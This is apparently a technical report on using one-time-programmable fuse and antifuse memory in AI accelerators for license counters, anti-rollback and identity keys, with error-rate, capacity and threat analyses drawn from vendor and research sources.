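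Thin insulators still make antifuses harder to read and write. Synopsys's antifuses need a read voltage above the normal logic supply to produce enough current, according to *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP* (Balachandran, 2025). The thinner the insulator, the more an unwritten cell leaks at that voltage, and the circuit may mistake the leakage for a 1. The charge pump is also harder to build because its own transistors have thinner insulators and must be larger to survive the write voltage, according to Lee's *Optimal OTP for Advanced Node and Emerging Applications*. That article, from eMemory, a Taiwanese company that licenses memory designs, says the company's cell eases the problem with a built-in voltage divider that reduces leakage during writing.

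TSMC has built a 16-kilobit antifuse memory at 5 nanometers and described it in two papers whose abstracts give very different error rates. The abstract of the conference paper, *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory in 5nm High-K Metal-Gate FinFET CMOS* (Chou, Li and colleagues), gives an "intrinsic" bit error rate of less than 1 per billion when the memory is written in the field. The abstract of the journal version, *A 16-kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory* (Chou, Chen and colleagues, 2021), gives less than 1 per million for the same quantity. Neither abstract explains the thousandfold difference. Error correction probably does not account for it, because "intrinsic" usually means before correction. Both abstracts report that the memory keeps its data for ten years at 125 °C.

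The higher rate, 1 error per million bits, is safer for planning and low enough for a small counter. At that rate, about one chip in 500 would have a bad bit among 2,000, compared with one in 500,000 at 1 error per billion.

### How the two compare

Lee of eMemory and Cooper (2018), writing for Synopsys in *Scalability, Security and Reliability with One-Time Programmable Non-Volatile Memory*, say that antifuse memories are smaller than eFuse memories and that the advantage grows with capacity. Both companies sell antifuses, but Intel's published cell areas support their claim that fuses shrink poorly. The difference matters for storing megabits of code. For a few thousand bits, the pump and control circuits probably affect the total area more than the cells do.

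Blowing a fuse takes a lower voltage than programming an antifuse but much more current, tens of milliamperes per fuse. An antifuse passes almost no current until its insulator breaks, and then the small transistor in the cell limits the current, probably to well under a milliampere. An antifuse pump therefore has to reach several volts but supply little current, while Intel's fuse pump only doubles its input voltage but has to supply a large current.

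The published failure rates favor antifuses, with fewer than one error per million bits for TSMC's antifuses and fewer than one per thousand for Intel's eFuses. The comparison is weak because both figures are upper limits and may partly reflect how many bits each company tested. Antifuses can also fail in more ways. Balachandran explains that too weak a break in the insulator leaves an incomplete conducting path, while too strong a write can damage the cell or break a neighboring cell's insulator. Very small cells are hard to break, and large ones may break in several places.

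Both kinds of bit can also change with age. Cooper points out that a blown metal fuse can grow back together, because electromigration can move metal into the gap as well as out of it. Attopsemi, which sells fuses, says it prevents this kind of failure by keeping the current below the point of thermal runaway, where heating feeds on itself. Antifuses can suffer what Balachandran calls "bake out", in which a poorly formed path stops conducting well enough and the bit reads as unwritten again. Synopsys says its cells retain data for at least ten years.

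For a license counter, the direction of an error matters more than how often it happens. Regrowth and bake-out both turn a 1 back into a 0, which could let the owner use a license twice. An error that turns a 0 into a 1 takes a license away from the owner. Zonenberg and colleagues accidentally caused this second kind of error when they milled an exposed chip with argon ions to prepare it for imaging. The milling turned every antifuse in the array into a 1, which would use up the whole counter on a licensed chip.

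Fuses are easier to read with a microscope than antifuses. After removing the layers above a fuse, an analyst can use a scanning electron microscope to see the gap in the metal or, in older fuses, the missing silicide. The break in an antifuse's gate insulator is too small to see this way. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that photographing antifuses one by one with a more powerful transmission electron microscope would take about a day and cost several thousand dollars per bit, or more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. Cooper and eMemory's Lee both present the difficulty of seeing antifuse bits as a security advantage.

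That advantage is now much weaker. Zonenberg and colleagues scanned the antifuses of a 40-nanometer Raspberry Pi microcontroller with a beam of positive ions, which leaves charge on the cells' contacts. A contact looks bright if the insulator has broken, because the charge drains away, and dark if the insulator is intact. After about a day of preparation, they read an array of 4,096 bits in roughly an hour. Because two cells share each contact, the image shows only whether at least one of the pair is a 1. The equipment costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent it out for about $200 an hour.

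Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4 RP2354 and a new Hacking Challenge* confirms the result, describes the work as painstaking and expensive, and lists the weakness as unfixed in the chip's next revision. The researchers expect the method to work on many other antifuse memories, though they showed it only on a 40-nanometer process. The method threatens secret keys but not a license counter, because the counter's value can be public.

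### What chipmakers can buy

OTP memory is available for the nodes that current accelerators use. For example, eMemory (2023) announced that its antifuse memory, NeoFuse, had passed the tests required to qualify on TSMC's 5-nanometer N5 process. eMemory (2024) reported that NeoFuse had also qualified on N4P, an improved version of N5, and that it needs no additional masks.

In June 2025 NeoFuse qualified on N3P, a 3-nanometer process, in sizes up to 4K words of 40 bits. That is about 164,000 bits, roughly 80 times as many as a 2,000-step counter would use. eMemory (2025) says that several customers had put it into N3P chips close to mass production. The table gives the company's own account of its progress, mainly from that September 2025 announcement.

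| TSMC process | Status of eMemory's OTP memory |
|---|---|
| 7 and 6 nm (N7, N6) | In production |
| 5 and 4 nm (N5, N5A, N4P) | Qualified; customers have chosen it for chips |
| 3 nm (N3P) | Qualified in June 2025; customers have chosen it for chips |
| 2 nm (N2P) | In development |

Synopsys also offers antifuse memory for 7 nanometers and below, and Balachandran describes it as proven in silicon. Attopsemi has a newer option for chipmakers that prefer fuses. It announced in 2026 that its metal fuse had worked on test silicon at 7 nanometers, after an earlier version at 12. Attopsemi argues that metal fuses get better as wires shrink, because a thinner wire takes less current to blow.

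The position at 2 nanometers is less settled. eMemory (2026) said on its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026 that it was still developing and qualifying OTP memory for 2-nanometer processes and their nanosheet transistors. Attopsemi says that its fuse can move directly to 2 nanometers, because the transistor only has to deliver current and its shape does not change how the fuse blows. The reasoning is plausible, but a successful test at 7 nanometers does not show that the fuse will work in a 2-nanometer product. Companies that make 2-nanometer processors still need somewhere to store identities and repair data, so some probably use their own fuses, as Intel does on its processes.

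### Who controls the write voltage

If a chip takes its high write voltage from a separate pin, the owner can disconnect that pin on the circuit board and leave everything else running. If the chip uses fuses, it can still read them from its normal supply, so it starts up and checks license 5 as usual, but it cannot record the number without the write voltage. If it starts work anyway, the owner can use license 5 again after a restart.

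Petrie's firmware scheme records the license number before it adds the allowance, but this order helps only if the chip confirms that the write worked. The chip should read the new bit back, preferably with a margin read, and refuse to start if the bit has not changed. An owner who withholds the voltage needed for the write then cannot use the license. The margin read also guards against an owner who supplies just enough voltage for a weak write that reads correctly at first but fades later.

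Checking that the write succeeded helps less with anti-rollback than with licenses. The chip can withhold a license until the write succeeds, but raising the minimum firmware version only stops the owner from running older firmware, so an owner who wants to keep running it benefits if the write fails. Petrie's signed report of the new minimum would help if the regulator required it before issuing any licenses, but it would not constrain a chip whose old firmware does not require licenses.

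A pump on the die removes the need for a separate pin. It draws on the same supply as the logic, so the owner cannot disconnect it without stopping the chip, but the owner still sets the supply voltage. Intel demonstrated writing down to 0.95 volts, while its 32-nanometer fuse array could operate at 0.5 volts. Some chips may therefore have a voltage range in which the logic runs and the fuses are readable but the pump is too weak to write. Firmware could detect this by checking Intel's power-good signal, and would have to refuse to continue without it.

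The owner can also affect reads by controlling the chip's power. In the hacking challenge that led to the imaging attack, researchers found a security flaw in how the Raspberry Pi chip's OTP memory behaves when it loses power during a read. Raspberry Pi fixed the flaw by changing the circuits around the memory.

Writing a bit still depends on a voltage source when that source is on the die. In Petrie's proposal for embedded off-switches, thousands of small security blocks each control part of an accelerator. One version of the block creates a nonce, a value used only once, by combining its own ID with a count of past licenses that it keeps in antifuses. The license must match the nonce. The high voltage for writing the antifuses comes from outside the block, probably from a charge pump that several blocks share, and Petrie warns that an attacker might be able to disable this source. A block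 whose count no longer rises would issue the same nonce again and accept the same license. Each block would therefore have to check its own antifuses before allowing more work, or one damaged pump could defeat every block that relies on it. Petrie notes that data the manufacturer writes in a trusted facility does not have this weakness, because the manufacturer finishes writing it before an attacker gets the chip.

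## Counting with bits that can be written only once

A license counter in OTP memory cannot go down, because a 1 cannot be changed back to a 0. This also rules out ordinary binary counting, which changes some 1s back to 0s as the count rises. The simplest alternative uses one new bit for every step. No code can do better, because every step must set at least one bit, so a chip can count only as many steps as it has unused bits.

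### One bit per step

In binary, 1 is 01 and 2 is 10, so a counter that goes from 1 to 2 has to set the left bit and clear the right one. OTP memory cannot clear a bit, so writing 2 over 1 gives 11, which is 3. The next number the counter can reach is 7, and then 15. A counter that skips the numbers in between gets 8 steps from an 8-bit field instead of 255.

Unary counting is simpler and gives the same number of steps. The counter's value is the number of bits that are 1, and each step sets one more bit.

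| Value | Binary | Unary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0000 |
| 1 | 001 | 0001 |
| 2 | 010 | 0011 |
| 3 | 011 | 0111 |
| 4 | 100 | 1111 |

Engineers also call this a thermometer code, because the row of 1s grows like the liquid in a thermometer. Nvidia's *OEM Ratchet Level*, part of the documentation for its car computers, uses this term for version counters that a device can raise after it leaves the factory. CHIPS Alliance calls the same pattern "one-hot" in its Caliptra documents, although "one-hot" usually means a pattern with exactly one 1.

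A short proof shows that no other code allows more steps. Let S(k) be the set of bits that are 1 after k steps.

1. Bits never return to 0, so S(k+1) contains every bit in S(k).
2. The chip has to be able to tell the new value from the old one, so S(k+1) must differ from S(k). It therefore contains at least one additional bit.
3. After k steps, at least k bits are 1. A memory of n bits has only n to set, so k cannot exceed n.

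The proof holds for any way of turning a pattern of bits into a number, so compression or encryption cannot get around it. It holds only if the chip has no other memory that survives a power cut.

The limit applies to the number of changes, regardless of their size. Some codes could go from 5 to 900 in a single write, but a unary counter would have to set 895 bits. A regulator should therefore number each chip's licenses 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it used one series for all chips, or based the numbers on the date as prepaid electricity meters do, each chip would waste bits on numbers it never received.

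### What write-once codes can and cannot do

Write-once memory can store changing data more efficiently than by unary counting. Rivest and Shamir introduced the idea in 1982 and showed its relevance to optical disks, according to *Capacity achieving multiwrite WOM codes* (2012). One of their codes stores a two-bit value in three cells and can later replace it with any other two-bit value.

| Data | First write | Second write |
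|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 111 |
| 01 | 100 | 011 |
| 10 | 010 | 101 |
| 11 | 001 | 110 |

Suppose the memory holds 01, stored as 100, and the new data is 10. The second-write pattern for 10 is 101, so the circuit only has to set the last cell. This works for every pair of values because the first write sets at most one cell, and the second-write pattern for any different value has a 1 in that cell. If the data has not changed, the circuit leaves the cells alone. To read the memory, the circuit counts the 1s. It uses the first-write column if there are none or one, and the second-write column if there are two or three. Storing the two values separately would take four cells instead of three.

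The savings grow with the number of writes. Over t writes, a code can store at most log₂(t + 1) bits per cell in total, whereas separate storage never stores more than one. *Capacity achieving multiwrite WOM codes* constructs codes that reach this limit for any number of writes, with efficient encoding and decoding. For example, if a chip has a 24-bit setting that changes every month for five years, storing the 60 values separately would take 1,440 cells. The limit allows as few as 243, although a memory this small might not get close to it.

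These codes save no space in a counter. By the same formula, a memory of t cells written t times can store an average of log₂(t + 1) bits per write, enough to distinguish t + 1 values. A unary counter with t cells already has t + 1 values, from 0 to t. Write-once codes save space when the new value could be almost anything, but a counter's next value is always one more than the last.

### A five-year budget

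The number of bits a chip needs depends on how often it counts. The table assumes continuous use for five years and also shows the total if every bit is stored three times, a common precaution against bad cells. The last column compares that total with the capacity of the largest version of eMemory's antifuse block for TSMC's 3-nanometer N3P process, which has 4,096 words of 40 bits, or 163,840 bits.

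| One step per | Steps in five years | Bits with three copies | Share of the 163,840-bit block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 60 | 180 | 0.1% |
| Day | 1,826 | 5,478 | 3% |
| Hour | 43,830 | 131,490 | 80% |
| Minute | 2,629,800 | 7,889,400 | 48 times its size |

The version counters that chips already have could support monthly counting. Caliptra's main firmware counters have 128 bits each, enough for more than ten years of monthly licenses if every bit counts a step. Storing three copies of each bit within the same 128 bits would leave only 42 steps, or three and a half years. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* recommends 128 steps with three copies of each bit, which takes 384 cells, so the extra cells have to come from a larger field or from redundancy in the fuse hardware. Daily counting would fill a 128-bit field in about four months but would use little of the 3-nanometer block.

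Hourly counting just fits in that block, as long as the chip needs little of it for keys, identities and repair data. The counter would occupy only about 0.2 square millimeters at the density of Intel's 14-nanometer fuses. Because all the 1s come before all the 0s, firmware can use binary search to find the boundary among some 3,300 words in about 12 reads.

Counting by the minute does not fit, since even a single copy of each bit would need 17 of the largest blocks. An array that size is physically possible, because 7.9 million bits at Intel's density would cover about 13 square millimeters, a few percent of a large accelerator die. But that is a lot of expensive silicon to store a number that fits in 22 bits of rewritable memory.

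### Why ordinary error correction fails

Memories often use an error-correcting code, which adds check bits to each word. A circuit calculates the check bits from the data when it writes the word. If a cell later fails, the data and check bits no longer match, and the mismatch identifies the bad cell. The OTP memory in Caliptra's reference design has 16-bit words and optionally adds 6 check bits to each.

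This works well for a key, which the chip's maker writes all at once. A counter changes the same word many times, and each change requires new check bits. In one simple code with four data bits and three check bits, the data 1000 has the check bits 110. When the counter sets its next bit, the data becomes 1100 and the check bits should become 011, but the first check bit cannot go from 1 back to 0. CHIPS Alliance warns that the integrity checks on such a field will most likely fail once it has two bits set, and recommends against this kind of error correction for version counters.

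A chip could use a new word of memory for each step and keep the normal check bits. The 3-nanometer block would then allow 4,096 steps, which would last 11 years if the chip counted daily but less than six months if it counted hourly.

Designers can also choose words whose check bits only ever gain 1s. OpenTitan, an open-source project for root-of-trust chips, does this to record a chip's stage of manufacture. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* describes words that can each be overwritten with another chosen value while keeping the check bits consistent. These words take up more space than a plain unary counter. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* allots 384 bits to a counter with 24 steps, or 16 bits per step.

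### Combining three copies

Storing three copies of each bit is simpler. The chip can OR the copies, which gives 1 if any copy is 1, or take a majority vote, which gives 1 if at least two are. The better choice depends on which errors are likely.

Let p be the probability that a cell that should be 1 reads as 0 (a missed bit), and let q be the probability that a cell that should be 0 reads as 1 (a false bit). Suppose each bit is stored in three cells that fail independently. Taking the OR of the cells misses a bit only if all three fail, which has probability p³, but produces a false bit if at least one is wrong. A majority vote misses a bit if two or three cells fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. The formula for false bits is the same with q in place of p.

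The example assumes a q of 1 in a million and uses p = 1 in 1,000, the highest failure rate consistent with Intel's published results for writing fuses.

| Method | Missed bit | Example | False bit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | p | 1 in 1,000 | q | 1 in a million |
| Three cells, OR | p³ | 1 in a billion | 1 − (1 − q)³ ≈ 3q | 3 in a million |
| Three cells, majority | 3p² − 2p³ | 3 in a million | 3q² − 2q³ | 3 in a trillion |

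When a counter with 2,000 steps is full, the chance that any bit is missing is about 2 in a million with OR and 0.6 percent with a majority vote. When the same counter is empty, the chance that it contains any false bits is 0.6 percent with OR and 6 in a billion with a majority vote.

CHIPS Alliance prefers OR because OTP bits are far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to turn into 1s by themselves. OR also suits a license counter, where missing a 1 does more harm than reading a false 1.

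Caliptra's decoder combines the copies and then counts the 1s. The value 2, for example, takes up six cells, 111 111. If one fails and the memory reads 101 111, each group still contains a 1, so the result is still 2. A decoder could instead use the position of the last 1, so that missed bits earlier in the row would not affect the result. But a single false 1 near the end would then use up almost the whole counter, whereas it uses up only one step when the decoder counts 1s.

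The formulas are too optimistic if the cells do not fail independently. An owner who lowers the supply voltage during a write can weaken all three copies at once. Copies protect against scattered defects, but the chip still needs a margin read, which is stricter than a normal read, to catch a weak write.

An antifuse counter may not need extra copies. Chou and colleagues give two error rates for TSMC's 5-nanometer antifuses, 1 per billion bits and 1 per million. At the lower rate, about one chip in 23,000 would have a bad bit in a single-copy hourly counter, which would take up only 27 percent of the 3-nanometer block. At the higher rate, about 4 percent of chips would have a bad bit, so whether a single copy is enough depends on which rate is right.

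### Recording a step before allowing the work

A licensed chip should check the license, set the next bit of the counter, confirm the write with a margin read and only then start work. OpenTitan's controller uses a different order for the secret tokens that authorize changes between stages of a chip's life. It raises its counter before checking the token, and it rejects any more changes after 24 attempts, successful or not. If it checked the token first, an attacker could guess a token, cut the power as soon as the guess failed, and try again without using up an attempt. Licenses don't need this protection because nobody can realistically guess a valid signature. Checking the license first also prevents anyone who can send the chip invalid licenses from using up its counter.

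A power cut during a write cannot lower a unary counter. If each step is stored in three cells combined with OR, the step counts as soon as one cell reads as 1, even if the power fails before the chip writes the other two. CHIPS Alliance expects the next start-up to complete any interrupted write. A license counter should do this too, because otherwise the new step would depend on a single cell.

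After a power cut, the firmware may not know whether its last write succeeded. Repeating "set the counter to 5" is safer than repeating "add one", which might count the same step twice. CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* defines a write command that has no effect when repeated with the same data and fails if the new data has a 0 where the memory already has a 1. The chip reads some parts of the memory through a buffer, and a write to those parts does not take effect until the next reset. A chip that has to confirm each counter step while running would need to keep its counter outside those parts.

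### Charging for use in advance

A usage meter can follow the same rule by counting each block of time as used before it begins. Suppose an owner has a license for 100 hours and has used 36. The chip sets bit 37, confirms that the write worked and starts the 37th hour. Ten minutes later the power fails. When the chip restarts, its counter reads 37, so it has to set bit 38 before doing any more work. The owner loses the remaining 50 minutes of the 37th hour.

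If the chip set each bit at the end of the hour instead, those ten minutes would not have been counted. Setting the bit at the start makes the count slightly too high after a power cut, so the owner has no reason to cause one.

A shutdown at a random moment wastes half an hour on average. An owner who restarts the chip every week would lose about 130 hours in five years, or 0.3 percent of the total. In Petrie's minimal design, the chip loses the rest of its license when the power goes off, so each shutdown wastes several days on average with the example license.

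Each restart also uses up a bit early. With three copies, the 3-nanometer block has room for 54,613 hourly steps, about 10,800 more than five years of continuous running requires. The spare steps are more than enough for weekly restarts, but a machine that crashed every ten minutes would use six steps an hour and fill the block in just over a year.

An hourly counter could also replace the separate license number. Each license would set a ceiling instead of an allowance, for example by letting the chip run until its counter reaches 5,000. Loading the same license again would not raise the ceiling, so the owner would gain nothing from a replay. The regulator would have to sign a higher ceiling for each new license, and it could see from the counter how much the owner had used.

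### Version counters in existing designs

Chips already use write-once counters to reject old firmware. These counters are mostly small, because the minimum version rarely changes.

| Design | What it counts | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | Minimum version of its main firmware | 128 |
| Caliptra | Changes of ownership state | 256 |
| Nvidia car computers | Minimum version of early boot software | 32, plus a number from the factory |
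| Nvidia Jetson Orin | Minimum version of a boot configuration file | 128 |
| Microchip root of trust | Minimum firmware version | 255 |
| OpenTitan | State changes and attempts | 24 |

In Caliptra's design, only the fixed boot code can raise the version counters. It does so before any replaceable firmware runs, and only when a correctly signed image requests it. When a counter is full, the chip keeps enforcing the highest minimum version but cannot raise it further, according to CHIPS Alliance. A chip with a full license counter, however, could not record another license, so it would stop working permanently once its last one ran out.

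Caliptra also has a bit that turns off all these version checks. It is meant for development and manufacturing, and CHIPS Alliance tells manufacturers never to set it on finished products. A licensing system with such a bit would need to prevent the owner from setting it, since one write would defeat every counter.

The ownership counter uses write-once bits to record a state that can change back and forth. An even count means the chip is unlocked, and an odd count means it is locked to an owner. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* explains that locking and unlocking the chip uses two bits, so 256 bits allow 128 cycles. It recommends at least 64 bits, or 32 cycles. Once the bits run out, the chip can no longer keep a record of a new owner through a power cut.

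Nvidia calls its version of anti-rollback "ratcheting". On its car computers, one part of the version number is set at the factory and the other by later updates. For the early boot software, Nvidia's *Ratcheting* lists 7 bits for the factory part and 32 bits for the later part. The factory writes its number only once, so it can use ordinary binary, and 7 bits cover 0 to 127. The later part has to use unary, so its 32 bits count only to 32. The chip adds the two parts, so the highest minimum version it can enforce is 159.

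The boot software checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature before it sets a bit. If any is unsuitable, it continues without writing and tries again at the next start. This is reasonable for a car, which should still start when its computer is too hot to record a version number. A license counter cannot work this way, because the owner controls the voltage and cooling and could postpone the write forever. The chip would have to withhold the license until conditions were suitable.

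Nvidia also guards against raising the minimum too far. Many devices keep two copies of their boot software so that one can replace the other if an update fails. The ratchet rises only to the lower of the two copies' version numbers, so it never blocks the backup. On chips with a certain security fuse set, the boot software then disables further fuse writes before it starts the operating system, which stops an attacker from making a device reject all its firmware. This lock would also block an hourly meter, which has to write while the chip is running. A separate protected circuit would need permission to write to the meter and nothing else.

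Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* states that the processor in the Jetson Orin, a family of small computers for robots and other devices, has too few fuses to give each later boot component its own counter. Nvidia instead lists the minimum versions of those components in a signed configuration file. The fuses store a minimum version for the file itself, in 4 fields of 32 bits, so the chip can reject an old copy. If an owner installs version 1 of a component when the file requires version 3, the chip stops during start-up.

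One counter can therefore protect a long list of other numbers. However, raising any of them requires a new signed file, and recording the file's new version in the fuses uses up one of the 128 steps. The running device cannot raise the numbers by itself because it cannot sign the file. A regulator could use the same arrangement to put other facts in a license, such as a minimum firmware version, and protect them all with the license number. It would not work for a usage meter, which the chip has to raise by itself.

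Microchip's *Holding Registers* lists a 255-bit anti-rollback counter and a 15-bit counter for the stages of a chip's life, both in eFuses. The counters are probably unary, since a 255-bit binary number would be far larger than a firmware version needs. The chip copies the fuse values into registers when it powers on. Microchip provides a lock that prevents further writing to the fuses that hold the chip's identity and keys, but it doesn't cover the two counters, which have to remain writable.

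The counters in the table have between 24 and 256 steps, consistent with Petrie's guess that an existing AI chip has tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. But this is weak evidence, because the counters show how many bits designers set aside for a purpose, not how many they left over. Nvidia's public H100 documentation does not settle the question either.

If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one for each license, licenses would have to last 18 days on average to cover five years. With three copies of each bit, the chip could count only 33 licenses, and each would have to last 55 days on average. With ten spare bits, licenses would have to last six months, or 20 months with three copies. Petrie suggests making up for a shortage of bits with larger allowances. But a chip that loses its remaining allowance at power-off would lose more each time, and a regulator trying to stop a chip by withholding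 new licenses would have to wait longer for the current one to run out.

The shortage mainly affects chips that already exist. A designer who plans for licensing from the start can include a larger OTP block. Daily licenses, with three copies of every bit, would use only 3 percent of the OTP block that eMemory offers at 3 nanometers.

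## Storing keys in one-time-programmable memory

OTP memory suits keys better than counters, because a chip can use the same key for its whole life. The harder problems are replacing a key that has leaked and keeping keys secret, though not every kind of key needs to be secret.

### What counts as a key

An identity secret is a random number that belongs to one chip. The chip derives a private key from it and uses that key to sign reports about itself. Nothing outside the chip needs the secret, and anyone who copies it can impersonate the chip.

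A trusted public key, such as the one used to check the manufacturer's signature on firmware, must be unalterable but need not be secret. To save space, chips usually store only a hash of it, a short fingerprint that is different for every key. The full key arrives with the firmware, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. One type of public key that Caliptra accepts, designed to resist quantum computers, is 20,736 bits long and would fill about 13 percent of eMemory's 3-nanometer block, while its hash takes 384 bits.

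A shared secret is a number that both the chip and an outside party hold. A regulator could use one to authenticate licenses, and the chip's check would be simpler than checking a signature. But the chip and the regulator's database would then each contain everything needed to forge a license. If every chip held the same secret, an attacker who extracted it from one could forge licenses for all of them.

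| Kind of key | Example in Caliptra | Secret? | Unalterable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity secret | 512-bit seed | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted public key | Hash of the manufacturer's keys | No | Yes |
| Shared secret | Key that authenticates certificate requests in the factory | Yes, on both sides | Yes |

A chip can sometimes check a password while storing only a hash of it. Caliptra's fuses do this for one debug password, so reading the fuses does not reveal the password.

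An attacker may still be able to alter a value in OTP memory by turning 0s into 1s. If chips had plain serial numbers, the owner of chip 6 (110) could set one more bit, turn it into chip 7 (111) and use that chip's license. A 384-bit hash of a key is much safer, because about 192 of its bits are already 1s. An attacker would need a key whose hash has a 1 in all of those places, which would take around 2¹⁹² attempts to find. But if the field is blank, an attacker could write any hash into it.

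Designers therefore lock completed fields. Caliptra's fuse controller stores a checksum for a group of fuses and then blocks further writes to the group, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. The lock still allows writes that destroy secrets when the chip is retired. Some fields must stay writable, such as the OpenTitan fuses that record a chip's lifecycle stage, because the chip may still have to move to a later stage.

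### From the fuses to an identity key

The main Caliptra specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024, revised July 2025) sets aside 512 fuse bits for the seed and 256 for "field entropy", random bits that the owner can add after buying the chip. These bits protect the owner against someone who copied the seed earlier, for example in the factory.

The fuses hold both values in encrypted form. CHIPS Alliance calls this obfuscation, since the key that decrypts them is on the same chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* describe what happens when the power comes on:

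1. The chip copies the fuse contents into registers, which lose them again when the power goes off. It then locks the registers against further writes, and Caliptra's processor starts.
2. A hardware engine decrypts the seed and the field entropy into the key vault, a set of slots whose contents software can use but not read.
3. The hardware clears both values from the registers, along with the decryption key.
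4. The boot code derives a manufacturer identity key (IDevID) from the seed and clears the seed from the vault.
5. It derives an owner identity key (LDevID), using the field entropy as well, and clears the field entropy.
6. It signs a certificate for the owner identity key with the manufacturer identity key, and clears the latter.

The derivation uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

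M = f(seed, label 1)

O = f(f(M, label 2), field entropy)

The manufacturer identity key comes from M and the owner identity key from O. Fixed text labels keep the results distinct. Someone who learns O cannot compute M from it. Someone who has stolen the seed can compute M but also needs the field entropy to compute O.

All this happens before any replaceable firmware runs. The firmware then gets its own key, which depends on O and on a hash of its code. Altered firmware gets a different key, so it cannot sign reports as the original. A flaw in the firmware also does not expose the seed or the manufacturer identity key, because they are no longer in the vault.

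The lock on the registers protects the public-key hashes too. Caliptra can update its firmware without a restart, so if the registers were not locked, a compromised program could replace a hash and make the chip accept forged firmware at the next update.

In a licensing scheme, the regulator should tie each license to the manufacturer identity, because the owner can add field entropy to change the owner identity key but not the manufacturer identity key.

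### What the encryption protects against

The encryption protects against someone who obtains the stored seed but not the decryption key, perhaps from a factory record or by tampering with the path between the fuses and Caliptra. It also limits a dishonest factory worker, who may be able to choose the value in the fuses but, without the decryption key, cannot predict the secret the chip will derive from it.

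In the simplest version, the decryption key is part of the chip's layout and is the same in every chip of that model. An attacker who gets it from one chip, or from the design files, can decrypt the seed of any other chip whose fuses they can read. CHIPS Alliance advises assuming that secrets built into the layout have low value, which falls to zero within "a number of quarters". A shared key also does not prevent cloning, since two chips with the same encrypted seed would have the same identity.

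The seed's secrecy therefore still depends on how hard the fuses are to read. CHIPS Alliance wants them shielded well enough that an attacker has to destroy the chip to read them. Researchers have read fuse contents from commercial chips. CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open the chip's package from its threat model, but a regulator could not exclude them, because the owner has the chip and plenty of time.

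A physical unclonable function (PUF) can give every chip a different decryption key. It is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random manufacturing differences, such as which way each memory cell tends to settle at power-on. The chip measures these differences at each start, corrects the errors and turns the result into a key, so the key does not exist while the power is off. CHIPS Alliance prefers a PUF to a shared decryption key, because an encrypted seed copied to another chip would then decrypt to a different value. The ROM specification also allows a PUF to replace the fused seed altogether. Either way, the chip usually needs some stored data to correct the errors. A PUF cannot hold a chosen value, so it cannot replace the fuses that hold a public-key hash, and it cannot serve as a counter.

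### Who writes the secret, and when

A new chip needs open debug ports so that the factory can test it, but the same ports could expose its secrets. To limit this risk, Caliptra records the chip's lifecycle stage in fuses. The chip can only move forward through the stages, and some moves require a password. The table simplifies the sequence in the CHIPS Alliance guide.

| Stage | What goes into the fuses | Open to debugging |
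|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nothing yet | Life-cycle controls only |
| Test | Passwords for later stages | Processors and test circuits |
| Manufacturing | Seed and public-key hashes | Life-cycle controls and, optionally, a chip-level port |
| Production | Owner's entropy, minimum firmware versions, revocation bits | Life-cycle controls only |
| Returned for analysis | No new keys | Processors and test circuits |
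| Scrap | 1s over all the secrets | Life-cycle controls only |

The factory adds the seed only after it has closed the test ports. A tester sends a request, and the chip's boot code takes 512 bits from the chip's random number generator, writes them to the fuses and locks them, so nobody outside the chip has to see the seed. The boot code does not need to encrypt the seed, because it can treat the random number as already encrypted. Decrypting it gives another random number.

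The manufacturer can instead generate the seed on a separate machine and send it to the chip. That machine could keep a copy or give several chips the same seed. CHIPS Alliance tells manufacturers to consider both risks.

The chip then derives its manufacturer identity key and sends out the public half with a certificate request. A secured machine at the manufacturer signs the certificate, which lets others recognize the chip as genuine. Someone on the factory network could replace the request with their own and get a certificate for a chip that does not exist. To guard against this, a Caliptra 2.x chip uses a shared secret to compute a check value for the request, and the signing machine verifies the value before signing.

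When engineers need to debug a chip that is already in production, the chip sends them its ID and a 384-bit random nonce, and they return a signature that covers both. When debug mode begins, the hardware clears the chip's secrets and substitutes fixed values (by default, all 1s for the seed), so the chip cannot sign reports with its real identity in this mode.

This protects the keys but not a licensing scheme. Checking a license takes only a public key, so a person who controlled the processor through a debug port might be able to skip the check and run the accelerator without a license. To prevent this, the accelerator's designers would have to disable computation in debug mode, or the regulator would need some control over who can authorize debugging.

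### A trusted key in the layout or in fuses

A manufacturer can also build a trusted public key into the chip's layout as fixed wiring. The key takes up no OTP memory, is never blank, and is the same in every chip made with the same masks. A regulator could check the design once and then inspect a sample of chips. With fuses, the factory could write a different key into some chips, so the regulator would need evidence from each one. Caliptra can supply that evidence because its signed reports include the hash of the manufacturer's keys.

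The disadvantage of fixing the key in the layout is that it must be chosen before the masks are made. If the matching private key leaks, new masks protect only future chips, and existing chips will go on accepting forged signatures. Fuses let the manufacturer choose the key much later and use different keys for different customers. A designer could combine the two by fixing several keys in the layout and using fuse bits to cancel them one at a time.

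Petrie's scheme keeps the regulator's key in the firmware, so replacing the key requires a firmware update and one increment of the version counter.

### Replacing a key

The manufacturer cannot overwrite a key in OTP memory, so it has to provide spares. In Caliptra, the 384-bit hash in the fuses covers a whole list of keys. The list contains hashes of four elliptic-curve keys, along with either 32 hash-based keys or four lattice-based ones. (The last two types are meant to resist quantum computers.) The list itself comes with the firmware. At start-up, the boot code makes these checks:

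1. It hashes the list and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It hashes the keys that signed this firmware and looks for them in the list.
3. It checks that the fuses do not mark either key as revoked.
4. It verifies the signatures.

One hash can thus cover 36 keys, whereas storing a separate hash for each would take 13,824 bits. The manufacturer revokes a key by setting its revocation bit and then signs new firmware with the next key on the list. It can do this n − 1 times with n keys, so the four elliptic-curve keys allow three changes and the 32 hash-based keys allow 31.

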